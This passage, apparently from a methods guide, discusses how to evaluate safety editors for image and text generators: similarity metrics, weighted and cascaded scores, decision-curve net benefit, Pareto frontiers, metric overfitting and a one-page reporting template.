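Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, used LPIPS in the same way to test SafePatch, a safety module attached to an image generator. The generator scored 0.7562 against COCO photographs both with and without SafePatch, and the nine other methods and settings they tested all scored between 0.7465 and 0.7699. These scores are too close together to separate careful edits from destructive ones. Both groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.76 probably comes from different versions or settings of LPIPS.

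SafeEditor's training data also gives reason to doubt that its edits are small. To make the training examples, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt of each unsafe picture and then had Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate a new picture from it. SafeEditor therefore learned from pairs in which any part of the picture might have changed. An evaluator could check the size of its edits by computing LPIPS between each picture before and after editing, outside the edit region.

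The intent score doesn't settle the question either. GPT-4o rated each picture good, fair or poor, and its instructions reward closeness to what the user wanted, an abstract or artistic treatment of the unsafe idea, and a positive emotional effect. A picture that avoids the unsafe content "without meaningful reinterpretation" counts as poor. A plain edit that clothes a nude figure and changes nothing else could therefore get a low rating, although it does exactly what a safety edit should. The unedited pictures scored lower than SafeEditor's, which would be hard to explain if the score measured only preservation.

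### A single weighted score

Many evaluators combine harm removal and preservation into one number. Park tested a common version for rewritten text:

Q = λ · (toxicity reduction) + (1 − λ) · similarity

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on removing harm, and the similarity is BERTScore against the original. On the 30 inputs from HateXplain, whole-sentence rewriting reduced toxicity by an average of 0.103 more than localised rewriting, but its similarity was 0.049 lower. The two methods tie when

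0.103λ = 0.049(1 − λ)

which gives λ ≈ 0.32. Localised rewriting has the higher average below that weight and whole-sentence rewriting above it. Park also counted how many of the 30 inputs the localised version won at each weight.

| λ | Inputs won by localised rewriting |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 86.7% |
| 0.2 | 70.0% |
| 0.4 | 43.3% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0.6 | 30.0% |
| 0.8 | 26.7% |
| 1.0 | 23.3% |

A researcher could therefore report either method as the winner by choosing the weight λ. In Park's averages for five language models on 300 posts, the two methods tie at weights between about 0.22 and 0.27, so their ranking depends on λ in the same way for all five models. When λ is below about 0.17, an editor that returns the toxic text unchanged beats both methods, with a score of 1 − λ.

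Even with an agreed weight, the result depends on the scales of the two scores. If the evaluator uses the rescaled version of BERTScore, again assuming b = 0.83, the gap in similarity grows from 0.049 to 0.288, and the weight at which the two methods tie rises from λ ≈ 0.32 to λ ≈ 0.74. At a weight of 0.6, which Park used for the main comparison of the five models, rescaling would make localised rewriting win instead of whole-sentence rewriting on the same outputs.

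Multiplying the scores, as Protasov and colleagues do, avoids choosing λ. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a competition that uses such a product. A rewrite that fails completely on one score gets zero, so a highly toxic copy of the original can't score well through similarity alone. But multiplying also involves a value judgment. A rewrite that scores 0.9 on non-toxicity and 0.7 on content gets the same result as one that scores 0.7 and 0.9, although many developers would not consider them equally good.

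### Giving the weight a meaning

Medical researchers have a way to express such a weight in terms that non-specialists can debate. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, discuss how to decide which men should have a biopsy for prostate cancer. If a man would accept a biopsy when his risk of cancer is at least 20%, but not below that, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test is then

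net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) · p / (1 − p)

where n is the number of patients and p is the threshold, here 0.2, so each unnecessary biopsy counts as a quarter of a detected cancer.

The same formula works for safety edits. For the one million outputs, if a missed harmful output is four times as bad as a needless edit, the system's benefit is 9,000 − 19,800/4 = 4,050. This is equivalent to catching 4,050 harmful outputs with no needless edits. The system is better than no editing if a missed harmful output is more than 2.2 times as bad as a needless edit.

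Suppose a more cautious system edits 80% of harmful outputs and 0.5% of harmless ones. It catches 1,000 fewer harmful outputs than the original system but makes 14,850 fewer needless edits. The original system is better only if a missed harmful output is more than about 15 times as bad as a needless edit. A company might think this is true of instructions to commit violence but not of mild insults, so it may need a different ratio for each kind of harm.

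Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing any test with treating everyone and treating no one. An evaluator should likewise include "edit everything" and "edit nothing" as comparisons. The basic formula treats all needless edits as equally bad and ignores collateral damage to harmful outputs. An evaluator who has human ratings can instead subtract a penalty for each damaged output, whether the original was harmful or harmless.

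### A minimum level of safety

A developer can also set a minimum level of safety and choose the least damaging editor that reaches it. In *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, which compares ways to handle conflicting goals in engineering, Jakob and Blume (2014) argue that experts often find such limits easier to set than weights. A safety team can discuss whether to accept 6% unsafe pictures from risky prompts, but few people have an opinion on whether λ should be 0.3 or 0.4.

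In the SafeEditor paper's results, SafeEditor and PromptGuard both qualify if at least 94% of pictures must be safe, and SafeEditor has the higher CLIP score. Raising the minimum to 95% leaves only PromptGuard, whose CLIP score is 7.5 points lower. At 97%, no method qualifies. Jakob and Blume warn that limits set too high leave a problem with no solution.

The minimum should also allow for sampling error. If each of the roughly 4,900 prompts produced one picture, the 95% confidence interval for SafeEditor's 94.35% would run from about 93.7% to 95.0%. A team that wants to be confident of reaching 94% should require the lower end of the interval to be at least 94%, which SafeEditor would narrowly miss.

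### Trade-off curves

An evaluator can postpone choosing a weight or a minimum by plotting a trade-off curve. Most editors have a strength setting, so the evaluator can run each one at several strengths and plot harm removed against damage. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Results that no other result dominates form the Pareto frontier. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SafeEditor narrowly dominates SAFREE on safety and CLIP score. SafeEditor, PromptGuard and no edit are all on the frontier, so choosing among them requires a value judgment.

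Curves allow fairer comparisons than single points, because one developer may have chosen a stronger setting than another. They also show how quickly damage grows. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) applied the same kind of safety adjustment to several image generators at different strengths. Flux1-Schnell became safer with little loss of CLIP similarity, while Z-Image lost similarity faster as its safety improved. A developer could therefore increase the strength more freely on Flux1-Schnell than on Z-Image.

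A weighted sum can miss some good compromises that a frontier includes. Suppose three editors score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on safety and 0.5, 0.65 and 0.9 on preservation. Neither of the others beats the middle editor on both measures, but no choice of weights ranks it first, because the other two average 0.7 on each measure. Jakob and Blume call this a serious drawback of weighted sums. Choosing the editor with the highest preservation score among those scoring at least 0.6 on safety would select the middle one.

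A curve's reliability depends on the scores plotted on its axes. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested DES, which makes an image generator safer by retraining the part that processes prompts. On harmless prompts, the edited generator's FID was slightly better than the original's (16.23 against 17.23), and its CLIP score was only a point lower (25.5 against 26.5). But its score on TIFA, the question-answering method, fell from 76.3 to 71.6. A curve based on TIFA would therefore show a clear loss that would not appear on one based on FID.

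*A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) gives a similar warning about generators adjusted to show more varied people. One of them, DeCoDi, dominated almost every setting of the others on variety and CLIP score, but the paper cautions that a frontier based on two scores can select unusable models, so someone should look at the images before choosing a point on the frontier.

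### Why developers still want one number

A person has to read a curve, which is impractical for decisions made very often. A team training an editor may have to compare hundreds of versions, and an automated process needs a rule for choosing the next one. Jakob and Blume recommend frontiers for new problems where little is known and a person makes the final choice. For tasks that recur with small changes, they argue that a single score can be the better tool. Competitions also need a ranking, and *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a study of training data for text detoxification, uses a joint score to produce one. If a company fixes its scoring rule in advance, a bad result is also harder to excuse.

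A single number doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, reports that Llama and OLMo fail in opposite directions, with one flagging too much harmless content and the other missing harmful content. A company might tolerate only one of these faults, but it couldn't tell from overall accuracy which one a model has.

Jakob and Blume's method, the cascaded weighted sum, is a useful compromise. Each goal has a priority and a threshold, and lower-priority goals add to the score only once every goal above them has passed its threshold. For a safety edit, preservation would add nothing to the score until residual harm passed its threshold, so an editor that returned the original unchanged could never rank first. A team could use this score to narrow hundreds of versions to a few, then compare those on separate measures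 of residual harm and collateral damage.

### Scores that have shaped the editor

A score stops being independent evidence once a developer has used it to train an editor or choose its outputs. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in machine translation in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. A language model wrote 20 candidate translations of each English sentence into Chinese, and the researchers used an automatic score to choose one. The table compares the chosen translations with the model's ordinary output on three scores, where higher is better. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks that rate translations, and chrF measures character overlap.

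| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Each score rose when it had helped to choose the translations, while the other two fell. By an earlier rule of thumb, a gain of more than one COMET point would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this figure is too high when COMET was used to select the translations, because they found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings.

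Model judges have the same problem. When a judge called Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, its own rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Switching to a related score only partly helps, because scores trained on similar data tend to share biases. The distortion was weaker when a score was used only to filter training data, but the systems still did best on the score used to filter their data.

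SafeEditor's evaluation carries this risk. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which training pictures were unsafe and how to change them, and later to judge the safety and intent of SafeEditor's results. If GPT-4o misses some kind of harm, SafeEditor may have learned to miss it too, and the test wouldn't reveal this. When they compared versions of SafeEditor, they measured safety with a separate classifier, which is a more independent check.

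A developer who generates several repaints and delivers the one with the best CLIP score should not cite CLIP as evidence that the content survived. A better final test uses human ratings and at least one score of a different kind, none of them used during development.

### A one-page report

The following template puts the results on one page. The examples describe an invented editor that repaints pictures.

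| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected use | Share of outputs likely to be harmful | 1% |
| Baseline | What the evaluator compared the edited output with | The same picture before editing |
| Edit region | Who marked it, how and when | Two people drew outlines before the edit |
| Noise floor | Scores when the editor has nothing to change | Background LPIPS of 0.02 |
| Residual harm | Harmful outputs that remain harmful, missed or badly edited | 12% (10% missed, 2% edited but still harmful) |
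| Collateral damage, harmful outputs | Share of edits that lost harmless content | 10% |
| Collateral damage, harmless outputs | False positive rate, and share of those edits that lost content | 2% edited, 10% of these damaged |
| Worst cases | Lowest scores, with the pictures | The 20 worst backgrounds, including four changed faces |
| Subgroups | Both failures by type of content, language and people shown | False positive rate of 5% for pictures of breastfeeding |
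| Uncertainty | Sample sizes and confidence intervals | Damage rate of 10% ± 2.6 points, from 500 rated edits |
| Scores used in development | Scores that trained the editor or chose its outputs | CLIP, so not used as evidence |

The subgroups should cover both the content and the people affected. Yousaf and colleagues found that DES lost 6.2% of its TIFA score overall but 13.0% on prompts about food, which few safety teams would think to check. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, notes that safety classifiers often flag too much content related to marginalised groups, and that recent findings show the same problem in German. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tests four moderation classifiers for unequal treatment by gender, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation and ideology. These categories are a reasonable starting list.

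When raters find no damage in a small subgroup, the report should give an upper limit on the damage rate instead of 0%. If they checked n randomly chosen edits from the subgroup, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so finding no damage in 50 edits is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%.
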